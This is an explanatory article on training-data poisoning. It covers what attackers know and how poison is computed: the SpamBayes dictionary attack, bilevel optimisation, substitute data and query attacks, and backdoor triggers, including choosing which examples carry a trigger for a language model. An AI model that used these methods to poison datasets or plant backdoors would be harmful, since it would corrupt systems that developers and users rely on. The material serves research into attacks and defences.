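# What a data-poisoning attacker needs to know: white-box attacks, black-box attacks and substitute data

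## Poisoning attacks and the four things an attacker may know

In a training-data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2006, first against spam filters and programs that recognise computer worms, and later against image classifiers and language models. The damage depends partly on how many examples the attacker can plant and partly on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has the victim's training data and learning algorithm can work out beforehand what a planted example will do instead of guessing. How much does that knowledge help, and how far can similar data from elsewhere replace it?

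### How a spam filter learns, and how it learns wrongly

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. The filter starts from a *training set*, a collection of old emails each labelled "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). It reduces each email to *features*, which are the words and other tokens in the header and body. The learning algorithm then computes a spam score for every word from how often it occurs in the spam and in the ham, and pulls that score towards a default value when only a few training emails contain the word. These scores are the filter's *parameters*. To judge a new email, the filter combines the scores of its most informative words and compares the result with two thresholds to label the email "ham", "unsure" or "spam".

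SpamBayes gets its parameters by counting, but most other learners, including neural networks, adjust theirs step by step to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are and is normally zero for a correct output. Given training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is the features and y is the label, training tries to find the parameters w that minimize the sum of the losses ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ).

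Neither procedure accounts for who wrote the examples. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains its filter every week or so on everyone's incoming mail, so an attacker can get an email into the training set by sending it. In their *dictionary attack*, each email contains an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The victim labels these emails as spam, and the next round of training raises the spam score of every word in them.

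The attack raises the scores of rare words most. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and a word occurs in two of the ham messages and no spam. Its raw score (its rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and ham) is 0. Adding 100 attack emails that contain the word raises its score to 0.98, whereas the score of a word that occurs in 2,000 ham messages rises only to about 0.05. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate email, but several rare words probably will. When attack emails made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on.

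### Kinds of attack

The dictionary attack is an *availability attack*, which is poisoning meant to raise the model's overall error. The spammer hopes the victim will stop using the filter and so see the advertisements.

A *targeted attack* changes the model's output only on chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a rival's bid to go to the victim's spam folder, and so sends the victim spam full of the names of the rival's company, products and employees. The filter handles the victim's other mail much as before.

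In a *backdoor attack*, the model misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. For a spam filter, the trigger might be an odd phrase that gets any message into the inbox. The attacker must also put the trigger in inputs after training, so a backdoor attack requires some control over both training and test data.

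In a *clean-label* attack, every poisoned example has a label that looks correct. This restricts the attacker's means, but the attack can have any of the goals above. The restriction is realistic when someone other than the attacker labels the data. For example, anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects malware, but antivirus programs label it. The dictionary attack is also clean-label, since the victim correctly labels its emails as spam.

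### Knowing and changing

What an attacker knows is separate from what the attacker can change. Nelson and colleagues limited what their attacker could change by letting it write any email body but not the headers, and by assuming that the victim would always train on the attack emails as spam. As for knowledge, the attacker can read SpamBayes's public source code but has not read the victim's mail. A spammer can add thousands of messages to a training set without having read any of it, while an employee may be able to read the whole set but not add to it.

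The *poisoning budget*, the number or share of training examples the attacker may add or change, is part of the attacker's capability. A small budget can still add a lot of data. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages in the SpamBayes experiment, the English-dictionary version of the attack contained seven times as many tokens as the original training set. Huang and colleagues also distinguished attackers who can insert a few examples with any content they like from attackers who can alter every example, but only slightly, such as someone who adds traffic to a network that a detector monitors.

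### The knowledge tuple

The notation that many later papers build on comes from Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. They write the attacker's knowledge as a list of four items, θ = (D, X, M, w):

- D is the training data, here the victim's old emails and their labels.
- X is the feature set, here the rule that turns an email into tokens.
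- M is the learning algorithm, together with the loss it minimises.
- w stands for the trained parameters, here the word scores.

A hat over an item means that the attacker only has an approximation of it. Muñoz-González and colleagues name three cases.

With *perfect knowledge*, the attacker knows all four things, θ = (D, X, M, w). They concede that this may not represent practical attacks, but use it to find an upper bound on the harm a system could suffer. Researchers disagree about how well this worst case represents real attackers.

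In *limited knowledge with substitute data*, written θ = (D̂, X, M, ŵ), the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but not the training set, and collects substitute data from a similar source (many papers say "surrogate data"). The parameters also get a hat because the attacker can only estimate them by training on the substitute data. The dictionary attack is a crude instance, which uses the English dictionary in place of the vocabulary of mail the attacker has never seen. Nelson and colleagues also tried the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The two lists shared about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list included the slang and common misspellings that people put in emails, and it caused the filter to misfile significantly more legitimate mail.

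*Limited knowledge with a substitute learner* is θ = (D, X, M̂, ŵ). The attacker has the victim's training data, perhaps because it is public, but does not know the algorithm, and so trains a *substitute model* and designs the poison against that. The poison *transfers* if it also works on the victim's model. The two models' parameters may not be comparable, as when one has word scores and the other has neural network weights. Muñoz-González and colleagues also put in this class an attacker who knows the victim's algorithm but cannot solve the optimisation problem against it, and so attacks an easier model. A hat on M can therefore reflect limited mathematics or computing power as well as limited knowledge.

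The tuple leaves out the inputs that the finished model will face. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) added these test data as a separate item, having found that some attacks depend on them. In the contractor's attack on SpamBayes, for example, knowledge of one future email matters more than knowledge of the victim's archive. Nelson and colleagues simulated attackers who could guess only part of the target message. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the target's words was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

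### From three axes to a government taxonomy

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) gave the first taxonomy of attacks. They sorted attacks by whether the attacker influences training or only probes the trained system, whether the attack aims at particular inputs or at any, and whether it lets harmful inputs through or makes the system unusable. They did not sort attacks by what the attacker knows. They assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, as is standard in security engineering. They also doubted that hiding the training set would help much, since anyone with some prior knowledge of the problem already knows part of what the set contains. But they left the question open, and the first item on their list of research directions begins, "How crucial is it to keep information secret from an adversary?"

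Five years later, several of the same researchers divided the attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the algorithm, the feature space and the data. In that 2011 paper, Huang and colleagues appealed to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that security should not rest on unrealistic hopes of secrecy. They also warned that assuming an all-knowing attacker may make the analysis too pessimistic. They thought the data was the most plausible of the three to keep secret, because many organisations already protect user data.

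*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) combines the attacker's knowledge, goal and capability in one general model, which an analyst can use to write the attack as an optimisation problem. Muñoz-González and colleagues extended this work to classifiers with more than two classes, and Cinà and colleagues later revised it.

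NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025) took its classes of poisoning attack largely from Cinà and colleagues. It distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything including the training data, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing but may be able to send the model queries. Attackers between these extremes are gray-box, and for them NIST refers to the FAIL framework of Suciu and colleagues. NIST wrongly classifies one of its early examples, the 2008 attack on SpamBayes, as white-box and describes the attackers as aware of the training data. Nelson and colleagues devised this dictionary attack for someone who lacks knowledge of the victim's email.

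### Parameters that do not exist yet

For an attack on a finished model, the most useful knowledge is the model's parameters, w. A spammer who knows a filter's word scores, for example, can pick words that bring a message under the threshold. A poisoner, however, has to make the poison before the target model exists. The victim will later train that model on the clean data D together with the poison D_c, and its parameters will be the w′ that minimises the training loss on D ∪ D_c. Any parameters the attacker can steal before then belong to a different model, trained without the poison.

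So the attacker has to predict w′, and for a model trained from scratch the prediction depends on D, X and M. Huang and colleagues observed that someone who knows the algorithm, the features and the data can reconstruct the learned classifier exactly. That person can also add poison and compute the resulting classifier. For SpamBayes, this means redoing the counts. For a neural network, the attacker also needs the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training examples but has no separate entry in the tuple. Huang and colleagues considered keeping a random starting state secret, but they noted that many starting states may lead to the same decisions, and they knew of no strong guarantee that such randomness gives a defender.

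Fine-tuning is the main exception. Many developers download a published model and train it a little further on their own data. In the version that Cinà and colleagues describe, the part of the model that extracts features stays fixed and the developer trains only a classification layer on top. An attacker who downloads the same model has most of the victim's final parameters before the victim starts training, and can compute how the finished model will represent any poisoned image.

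Knowing the current parameters also helps an attacker when a system keeps retraining on the data it has accepted. Barreno and colleagues analysed a detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its past data and treats everything inside as normal. An attacker who knows the current centre can place points at the sphere's edge, in the direction of the input they want accepted, so that retraining moves the sphere that way. Even this fully informed attacker needs at least N(eᵈ − 1) attack points to move the centre by d radii, or about 1.7N for one radius, where N is the number of honest points supporting the sphere at the start.

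### What "black-box" means

Papers on poisoning use "black-box" for attackers in quite different situations. In *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on detecting poisoned examples, a black-box attacker knows none of the four items but can get a substitute dataset with a similar distribution. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose which images to poison for a backdoor, and its black-box attacker has the victim's entire clean training set. In *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026), another backdoor paper, the attacker does not even know the victim's task. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), which attacks models that sort unlabelled images into groups, uses the term in nearly the same way as *De-Pois*.

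| Source | What the "black-box" attacker has of the data | What the attacker has of the model |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Little or nothing | At most, answers to queries |
| Chen and colleagues | Substitute data with a similar distribution | Nothing |
| Yang and colleagues | The complete clean training set | Nothing |
| Feng and colleagues | Public or synthetic stand-ins, without knowing the task | A substitute model |
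| Zhou and colleagues | Data with a similar distribution | A substitute model |

In the tuple notation, Yang and colleagues' attacker is a case of limited knowledge with a substitute learner. The term "white-box" is also used inconsistently. Feng and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and the distribution of the data but holds only a small dataset of their own. This attacker knows less about the training data than Yang and colleagues' black-box attacker. Cinà and colleagues similarly object that the literature generally calls attacks that rely on transfer black-box, although these attacks assume partial knowledge of the training data, the model or both.

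From here on, a *white-box* attacker knows all four items, a *grey-box* attacker knows some of them, and a *black-box* attacker knows neither the training data nor the model and must approximate both. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes and the attack by Yang and colleagues are both grey-box by these definitions.

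## How a poisoning attack is computed, and where substitute data enters

Nelson and colleagues could predict a dictionary email's effect from SpamBayes's scoring formula. In most other learners, the effect of a planted example is hard to predict because it shifts many parameters by amounts that depend on the rest of the training set. In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov framed the design of poison as an optimisation problem for attacks on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Most later attacks of this kind solve a version of this problem.

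### One problem inside another

Muñoz-González and colleagues write the attacker's task as two nested problems, which in slightly simplified notation are:

maximise A(D_val, w′) over all poison D_c in Φ,

where w′ minimises L(D ∪ D_c, w) over w.

The lower line describes the victim's training. L is the training loss on the clean data D and the poison D_c together, plus any penalty the learner puts on large parameters, and w′ is the resulting parameters. The upper line describes the attacker's problem. D_val is a set of clean examples held out of training, A is the trained model's loss on them, and Φ is the poison the attacker can plant, such as emails with any body but genuine headers. The poison affects A only by changing w′, so the attacker cannot evaluate candidate poison without working out what model it would produce.

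To pursue other goals, the attacker only has to change A. To make a digit classifier read 8s as 3s, Muñoz-González and colleagues labelled held-out 8s as 3s and looked for poison that minimised the loss on those false labels. Poison making up less than 4% of the training set raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%. In the backdoor attack Cinà and colleagues describe, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the held-out inputs and also keeps the loss on clean inputs low so that the victim doesn't notice the attack.

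Solving the inner problem requires D, X and M but not w. The outer problem also requires clean held-out data, which the knowledge tuple does not list. In Muñoz-González and colleagues' perfect-knowledge attacks on spam and malware detectors, the victim trained on 100 examples and the attacker had another 400 for validation. Because the attacker tunes the poison to those 400 examples, the error on them overstates the damage, so the researchers measured the damage on a third set.

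A poisoning attack on a one-parameter regression can be computed by hand. Suppose the victim fits y = wx by least squares, so w = Σxy / Σx². On the clean data D, both sums are 10, so w = 1. The attacker wants w as low as possible and may add two points, with x and y between −1 and 1. Each point adds xy to the numerator and x² to the denominator. The best choice for each point is (1, −1) or, equally, (−1, 1), which lowers w to (10 − 2)/(10 + 2) ≈ 0.667. The attacker needs to know only the two sums from D to compute this.

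### Following the gradient

With hundreds of features and thousands of parameters, the attacker has to search. The usual method is gradient ascent on one poison point at a time, changing its features x_c and keeping its label y_c fixed. At each step, the attacker computes how fast A rises as each feature of x_c changes, moves x_c a little in the direction of the steepest rise, brings it back into Φ if it has left, and retrains the model. The attacker repeats this until the gains become negligible. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) allowed up to 1,000 steps and found that about a hundred were usually enough.

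Since x_c acts on A through w′, the chain rule gives

dA/dx_c = (∂w′/∂x_c)ᵀ ∇_w A.

The factor ∇_w A is how the held-out loss changes with each parameter, and it is easy to compute from D_val and w′. The other factor, ∂w′/∂x_c, is how the trained parameters move when the poison point moves. This is the hard part, because w′ comes out of a training procedure and usually has no formula. What the attacker can use is a condition that w′ satisfies. At a minimum of the training loss, the loss is flat in every direction:

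∇_w L(D ∪ {(x_c, y_c)}, w′) = 0.

If x_c moves slightly, w′ has to move as well to keep this true. Differentiating the condition with respect to x_c gives

∇_x∇_w L + (∂w′/∂x_c)ᵀ H = 0,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the parameters. It describes how sharply the training loss curves around w′. Solving for ∂w′/∂x_c and substituting gives the *implicit gradient*:

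dA/dx_c = −(∇_x∇_w L) H⁻¹ ∇_w A.

Here ∇_x∇_w L is the change in the poison point's loss gradient with respect to the parameters as the point moves. Multiplying by −H⁻¹ converts that change into a shift in the trained parameters, which is larger in directions where the training loss is flatter. Multiplying by ∇_w A then gives the resulting change in A, the attacker's measure of damage.

In the regression, take L as half the sum of squared errors and let the attacker's objective be −w, so that ∇_w A = −1. Suppose there is one poison point so far, at x_c = 0.5 and y_c = −1. Then w′ = 9.5/10.25 = 0.927 and H = 10.25. The mixed derivative ∇_x∇_w L is 2w′x_c − y_c = 1.927, so the gradient is 1.927/10.25 = 0.188. It is positive, so the attacker increases x_c until it reaches the limit of 1.

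D enters the formula through w′ and through H, to which every clean example contributes. M determines the form of L, and X determines the variables with respect to which the attacker differentiates. The attacker recomputes w′ after every step.

This calculation takes a lot of memory and time for large models. For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked an image network with 450,000 parameters, for which H would have about 200 billion entries. Attackers can avoid writing H down by solving Hv = ∇_w A for the single vector v. This requires only products of H with a vector, which they can approximate from the difference between two gradients. But they still have to train the model until the flatness condition holds, and developers often stop training neural networks well before that. In *Optimizing ML Training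 with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) add that the implicit gradient is reliable for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, but loses its guarantees for large neural networks.

Researchers are still working on this step. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, start from the same two-level problem and identify inverting H as the main computational burden of an earlier attack on linear regression. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses data poisoning to test approximations that need less computation. Demontis and colleagues point out that when a learner has no useful derivatives, as with a random forest, the attacker can take gradients on a differentiable substitute model instead.

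### Running training backwards

*Back-gradient optimisation*, which Muñoz-González and colleagues brought to poisoning from work on tuning training settings, does without the flatness condition. It treats the model as the result of T steps of gradient descent, w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇_w L(w_t), where η is the step size. Each step is an ordinary formula that the attacker can differentiate, and the chain rule links them together:

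1. Train for T steps and compute ∇_w A at the final parameters w_T.
2. Go back one step. Work out how x_c affected A through that one update, and add this to a running total.
3. Adjust ∇_w A so that it refers to the parameters before the update, and reconstruct those parameters by undoing the update.
4. Repeat until the start of training. The total is the gradient dA/dx_c.

By undoing the updates, the attacker avoids storing every intermediate version of the model. T can also be small, such as 200 for a network with ten hidden neurons, 100 for logistic regression and 60 for the digit classifier. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) compares the method with two earlier attacks that both need H⁻¹, and attributes the method's speed to this incomplete training.

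The attacker still needs D, X and M, but M now includes the step size, the number of steps and the starting point, because the parameters after a truncated run depend on all three. These settings do not affect the final parameters if the training loss has a single minimum and the victim reaches it. An attacker who stops at 60 steps while the victim trains to the end is already working with an approximation of M.

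Muñoz-González and colleagues say that gradient descent with a fixed step size can be run backwards exactly. Engstrom and colleagues say that it cannot, and that reversal also suffers from rounding errors. The regression supports Engstrom and colleagues on exact reversal. With a step size of 0.01, one step of training on the clean data moves w from 0 to 0.1. Undoing that step exactly requires the gradient at 0, which the attacker no longer has. The published algorithm uses the gradient at 0.1 and arrives at 0.01 instead of 0. The error is small for small steps, but it can build up over a long run.

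Engstrom and colleagues' method, REPLAY, saves a few intermediate training states and reruns training from the nearest one to recover the others. They used it to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, whereas the strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same limits. Muñoz-González and colleagues had barely raised the error of their image network, though they used only 10 poisoned points among 1,000 examples.

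Engstrom and colleagues' attacker knew the training set and the algorithm but did not rely on one random seed. After each adjustment of the poison, the researchers trained a new model from a fresh random start on reshuffled data. They had to alter M because gradients through a standard training routine were often infinite or useless, so they designed the poison on a smoother version of the network. When they used the same poison on the standard version, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop of about ten points compared with roughly fourteen on the smoother version.

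### Putting hats on the unknown items

Nothing in these calculations requires that the data be the victim's. A black-box attacker solves the same two-level problem with approximations in place of the real items. Demontis and colleagues describe such an attacker as (D̂, X, M̂, ŵ). The features are known, which is reasonable for images, where they are the pixels, and the attacker cannot query the victim. The procedure is:

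1. Collect substitute data D̂ from a similar source and split it into a training part D̂_tr and a validation part D̂_val with no examples in common.
2. Choose a learning algorithm M̂ and train it on D̂_tr plus some starting poison, often copies of ordinary examples with their labels changed. This gives the substitute model, with parameters ŵ.
3. Compute the substitute model's loss on D̂_val and the gradient of that loss, move the poison, retrain, and repeat.
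4. Plant the finished poison in the victim's data. The victim trains M on D ∪ D_c and gets parameters the attacker never sees.

The attacker substitutes D̂_tr for the clean examples that will counteract the poison when the victim trains, and D̂_val for the inputs on which the attacker wants errors. Even a white-box attacker needs data to represent those inputs, so hiding the training set deprives the attacker only of the clean training examples.

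If D̂ differs from D, or M̂ from M, every factor in the gradient is somewhat wrong. These errors matter only to the extent that they lead the search to different poison, so Demontis and colleagues compare the direction of the substitute's gradient with that of the victim's.

In the regression, suppose the attacker has never seen the victim's data but has substitute data with Σx² = 12 and Σxy = 11, which give a slope of 11/12 = 0.917. For a poison point at x_c = 0.5 and y_c = −1, the gradient is 0.152 instead of the 0.188 computed from the victim's data. It is too small but has the right sign, so the search again ends at (1, −1). The attacker plants two such points and predicts a slope of 9/14 = 0.643, while the victim gets 0.667. With the real data, the attacker would have planted the same points and only predicted the slope more accurately.

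Even a much worse substitute would have led to the same two points, as long as the slope stayed above −½, because moving x_c towards 1 then always lowers the slope. The limits on x and y mostly determine the points. The example is favourable to the attacker in this respect, since in some other problems the best poison depends on the details of the particular sample.

Some published attacks rely on the same property. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe one, StatP, an attack on linear regression by Jagielski and colleagues that works without solving the two-level problem. The attacker draws points from a bell-shaped distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, and pushes each feature to the nearest end of its allowed range. The attacker then queries the model and sets each point's label to the extreme opposite the prediction. In the one-parameter regression, a point pushed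 to x = 1 would get the prediction 1 and therefore the label −1, which is the optimal poison. But a defence that discards extreme values can catch such points.

### Asking the victim instead

Cinà and colleagues distinguish these transfer attacks from black-box *query attacks*, in which the attacker sends inputs to the victim's model and uses its outputs to refine the attack. Query attacks are common against models that are already trained, where each test takes one prediction. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box work on poisoning relies on substitutes.

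The reason is that solving the inner problem means retraining the victim's model. To learn how good a poison point is, the attacker has to plant it, wait for the victim to retrain, and measure the new model's errors. The simplest way to estimate a gradient from such tests is to change one feature at a time, which takes one retraining per feature plus one for comparison. The emails in Muñoz-González and colleagues' spam experiment have 54 features, so one gradient step for one poison point would take 55 retrainings. If the victim retrains weekly, as Nelson and colleagues assumed, that would take more than a year.

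An attacker can use fewer queries by changing all the features at once in a few random directions. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019) do this in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* and prove a bound on the error of the gradient estimate. The bound contains a term that grows with d/q, where d is the number of variables and q the number of directions tried, so trying fewer directions makes the estimate noisier. They tested the method on logistic regression, adding one shared perturbation to 15% of the training examples. After 50,000 iterations, accuracy had fallen from 94% to below 70%, about as far as with true gradients.

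However, their attacker could query the training loss for any poison and any parameters. With five random directions each for the poison and the parameters, the attack takes at least 500,000 evaluations of the loss. It avoids retraining because the attacker adjusts the parameters alongside the poison. A real victim who keeps the training data private would have no reason to answer such queries, so the result is stronger evidence that an attacker can do without gradients than that they can do without access.

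*Pick Your Poison* (2026), by Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, shows how much computation a poisoning attack on a language model can require. The attacker has already fixed a trigger and has to decide which examples should carry it. There are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 examples from 900 candidates, and testing one set means fine-tuning the model and measuring how often the backdoor works. In practice, an attacker can run a few hundred tests. The researchers use them to train a small model that predicts a set's success from its text, then test only the sets it ranks highest. A predictor trained on small fine-tuning runs remained useful for choosing poison for full-scale ones.

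A victim will not fine-tune a model hundreds of times at an attacker's request, so the attacker would have to do most of these runs on their own copy of the model or through a fine-tuning service, using clean data like the victim's. This again amounts to training substitutes.

### Poison without optimisation

Some attacks skip the calculation. In a *label flip*, the attacker gives some inputs wrong labels without changing the inputs themselves. Flipping labels at random requires only the ability to set them, not knowledge of D, M or w. Finding the most damaging flips is harder. Cinà and colleagues report that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, so attackers use heuristics. These heuristics can also run on substitute data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite a regression attack by Müller and colleagues that uses a substitute training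 set and moves each chosen label to one of two extreme values.

Random flips are usually weaker than optimised poison. When Muñoz-González and colleagues put 10 poisoned points among 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, optimised poison raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, and random flips raised it to 2.1%. In a larger test on all ten digits, optimised poison making up less than 6% of the training set nearly doubled the error, a much larger increase than random flips caused.

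Backdoor attacks with a fixed trigger, such as the patch in BadNets, lose less by skipping the optimisation. The victim's model learns to associate the patch with the attacker's chosen label during training, since the patch is an easy way to predict that label. The attacker needs to know what kind of input the model takes and which classes it uses, but not the rest of the training set, the architecture or the parameters. Cinà and colleagues note that such triggers take less computation than optimised ones but may be less effective and easier to detect. Success can also depend heavily on which examples carry the trigger. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests on an eight-billion-parameter language model, varying only that choice produced success rates from 3% to 80%.

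## What proofs say about hiding the training data or the learner's random choices

In the one-parameter regression, an attacker with substitute data planted the same two points as an attacker with the victim's data. To find out when seeing the victim's data matters, theorists compare two attackers. A *data-aware* attacker sees the training sample before choosing the poison. A *data-oblivious* attacker knows the distribution the examples come from but must choose the poison without seeing the sample. Statisticians call these attackers "adaptive" and "oblivious".

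An attacker who collects more data from the victim's source learns the distribution more precisely, but never learns which examples the victim drew. Substitute data can therefore give an attacker at most the knowledge that a data-oblivious attacker has. If a data-oblivious attacker provably fails, no amount of substitute data will make the attack work. Real black-box attackers usually know less, since their substitute data is finite and may come from a somewhat different source.

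### A weakness that only the sample reveals

Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, gave what they believe is the first proof that an attacker who sees the training data can be more powerful than one who doesn't. Their setting is feature selection. For example, a learner might have a table with thousands of gene measurements for each patient and a score for how ill the patient is. The learner has to find the few genes that affect the illness. The attacker, perhaps a drug company with a product to advertise, wants the learner to pick a gene unrelated to the illness.

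Deng and colleagues define the data-oblivious attack as a game:

1. The attacker knows the selection algorithm and the distribution of the data, and hands over k poisoned rows, each of limited size.
2. A challenger draws n clean rows from the distribution.
3. The challenger runs the algorithm on the clean rows alone, and then on the clean and poisoned rows together.
4. The attacker wins if the two runs select different features.

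In the data-aware game, the challenger draws the clean rows first and shows them to the attacker, who then makes the poison. The rules are otherwise the same, so any difference in the attacker's chance of winning comes from seeing those rows.

The algorithm is LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Up to a constant factor, it picks the coefficients θ that minimise

‖Y − Xθ‖² + 2λ‖θ‖₁,

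where X holds the features, Y the outcomes, ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero. LASSO "selects" the features whose coefficients are not zero.

Deng and colleagues prove that for any number k of poisoned rows and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, there is a feature-selection problem with normally distributed data where

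- LASSO very probably selects the right features from clean data,
- no data-oblivious attacker wins with probability above ε₁, and
- some data-aware attacker wins with probability at least ε₂.

The two probabilities could be 1% and 99%.

The proof relies on LASSO's rule for leaving a feature out. For each row, the rule takes the product of the feature's value and the part of the outcome that the model has not explained. The feature's coefficient stays at zero as long as the sum of these products lies between −λ and λ. A poisoned row with a 1 for the chosen feature, zeros elsewhere and an outcome of 1 adds 1 to the sum. The sum for a typical irrelevant feature is near zero, so if λ is 50, the attacker needs about 50 such rows to bring the feature into the model. But the sum for some irrelevant feature may happen to be 46 in this sample, and then five rows are enough. Deng and colleagues call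 such a feature *unstable*.

Every irrelevant feature has the same small chance of being unstable, however many features there are, so with enough features almost every sample contains an unstable one. If the chance is one in 1,000 and there are 10,000 irrelevant features, more than 99.99% of samples contain at least one. The data-aware attacker can find and attack an unstable feature, but the data-oblivious attacker has to guess, and guesses right about once in a thousand tries. Attacking many features at once doesn't help them, because each row has a limited size and pushing one feature harder leaves less for the others.

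This is an existence proof, and it uses a problem that favors the result. All irrelevant features look alike in the distribution, so knowing the distribution doesn't help the attacker choose which one to target. Deng and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with attackers who had seen part of the data. These attackers all used the same kind of poisoned row and differed only in which feature they chose. In the synthetic experiment, with 300 rows and 500,000 features, the researchers showed the attacker a random share of the rows, from none to all in steps of five percentage points. They then counted the poisoned rows needed to get the chosen feature into the model, averaging over 30 random selections of the rows shown. An attacker who had seen nothing needed far more poisoned rows than one who had seen everything.

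Two medical datasets, SMK and TOX, gave similar curves. SMK has 19,993 gene measurements for each of 187 smokers, some with lung cancer, and TOX has 5,748 for each of 171 patients. Even with half of the data, the attacker could not identify the most unstable gene, which Deng and colleagues attribute to noise. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel is a feature, is less noisy, and the number of poisoned rows fell faster there as the attacker saw more of the data.

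Judging by these experiments, a substitute set of about 90 smokers would probably have helped the attacker little, because half of the victim's own rows should be at least as useful as the same number of fresh rows from the same source. However, the attacker who had seen no data picked a feature at random, and so knew less than the data-oblivious attacker in the theorem. Real genes differ, and an attacker with a lot of substitute data could work out which ones tend to be unstable. The experiments do not measure how much that would help.

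### How many samples secrecy saves

Deng and colleagues fixed the learner in advance, but a victim who knows that the attacker hasn't seen the data might choose a different learner that exploits this. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) lets the victim use the best possible method against each attacker and compares how much data the victim needs in each case.

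Their task is to test the mean of a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) in d dimensions. The samples come either from a Gaussian centred at zero or from one whose centre is at least α away from zero, and the tester has to decide which. The attacker controls a share ε of the samples. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed against a data-oblivious attacker is

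max( √d/α², dε³/α⁴, min( d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α² ) ),

and against a data-aware attacker it is

max( √d/α², dε²/α⁴ ).

The data-aware formula comes from earlier work by Narayanan. Both formulas apply when ε is somewhat smaller than α, since otherwise the attacker can hide the shift completely.

For d = 10⁸, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the tester needs about √d/α² = 1 million samples with no attacker, about 4.6 million against a data-oblivious attacker, and about 100 million against a data-aware one. Hiding the sample from the attacker therefore reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about 20.

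The difference can be seen in the simplest tester, which adds all n samples together as vectors and checks whether the squared length of the total is too large. The squared length is about nd if the true mean is zero, and larger by about α²n² if the mean has shifted by α. Suppose the true mean is zero and the attacker wants the tester to report a shift. The poison changes the squared length partly through the inner product of the sum of the poisoned samples and the sum of the clean ones. A data-aware attacker can see which way the clean sum points and line the poison up with it. This can add about εn^(3/2)√d without making the poisoned points look unusual. Setting that equal to α²n² and solving for n gives dε²/α⁴, the second term in the data-aware formula.

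The data-oblivious attacker must choose a direction before the clean samples exist. In many dimensions, a direction chosen in advance is almost perpendicular to a random one, with a typical correlation of 1/√d, or 1/10,000 here. With 4.6 million samples, the tester looks for an excess of about 2 × 10¹¹. A data-aware attacker can fake about 10¹², while a data-oblivious attacker gets only about 5 × 10⁹ from the same term.

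If the mean has shifted, even a data-oblivious attacker can cancel the excess by planting points on the opposite side, because it knows the distribution and therefore the direction of the shift. But these points increase the spread of the data along that direction, and Canonne and colleagues' tester also checks the spread.

Cleaning the data can undo the benefit of secrecy. A defender who looks at the whole sample and throws out suspicious points may also throw out some clean ones, and the poison affects which ones. This breaks the independence between clean and poisoned points that the tester relied on. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sample at random, working out a filtering rule on one part and applying it only to the other.

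One reason not to expect savings like this in general is that they disappear in closely related tasks. Estimating the mean, rather than testing whether it is zero, takes about d/α² samples against either attacker. Canonne and colleagues report that the savings also seem to disappear in covariance estimation and linear regression.

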